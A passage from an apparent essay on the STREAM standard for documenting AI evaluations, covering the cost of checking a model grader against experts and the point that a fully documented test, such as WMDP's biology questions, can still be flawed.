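Most fields in the record take little work to fill in. The evaluation software needs the credit rule and the number of attempts to calculate a score, and it can count the responses without a readable answer. For a multiple-response test, this count would at least show the maximum number of refusals, provided that models do not select letters when they refuse.

Unlike the other items, checking a model grader against experts is expensive. In STREAM's invented examples, three experts check 192 responses, and grading a question takes eight minutes. If each expert graded all the responses, this would take about 77 hours and cost roughly $15,000 at the $200 an hour that another STREAM example gives for experts. That is a lot for a small outside evaluator, but not for a developer of frontier models. The developer also need not repeat the check for every model if the grader, rubrics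 and type of answers stay much the same.

A fully documented test can still be a bad one. A developer could document every required detail of WMDP's biology questions, even though always choosing the longest option scores 46% on them. McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge that a report can meet their STREAM standard even if its evaluations or risk assessments are highly flawed, as long as it gives outside reviewers enough information to notice the flaws. They therefore warn against using STREAM to judge whether a model is safe.
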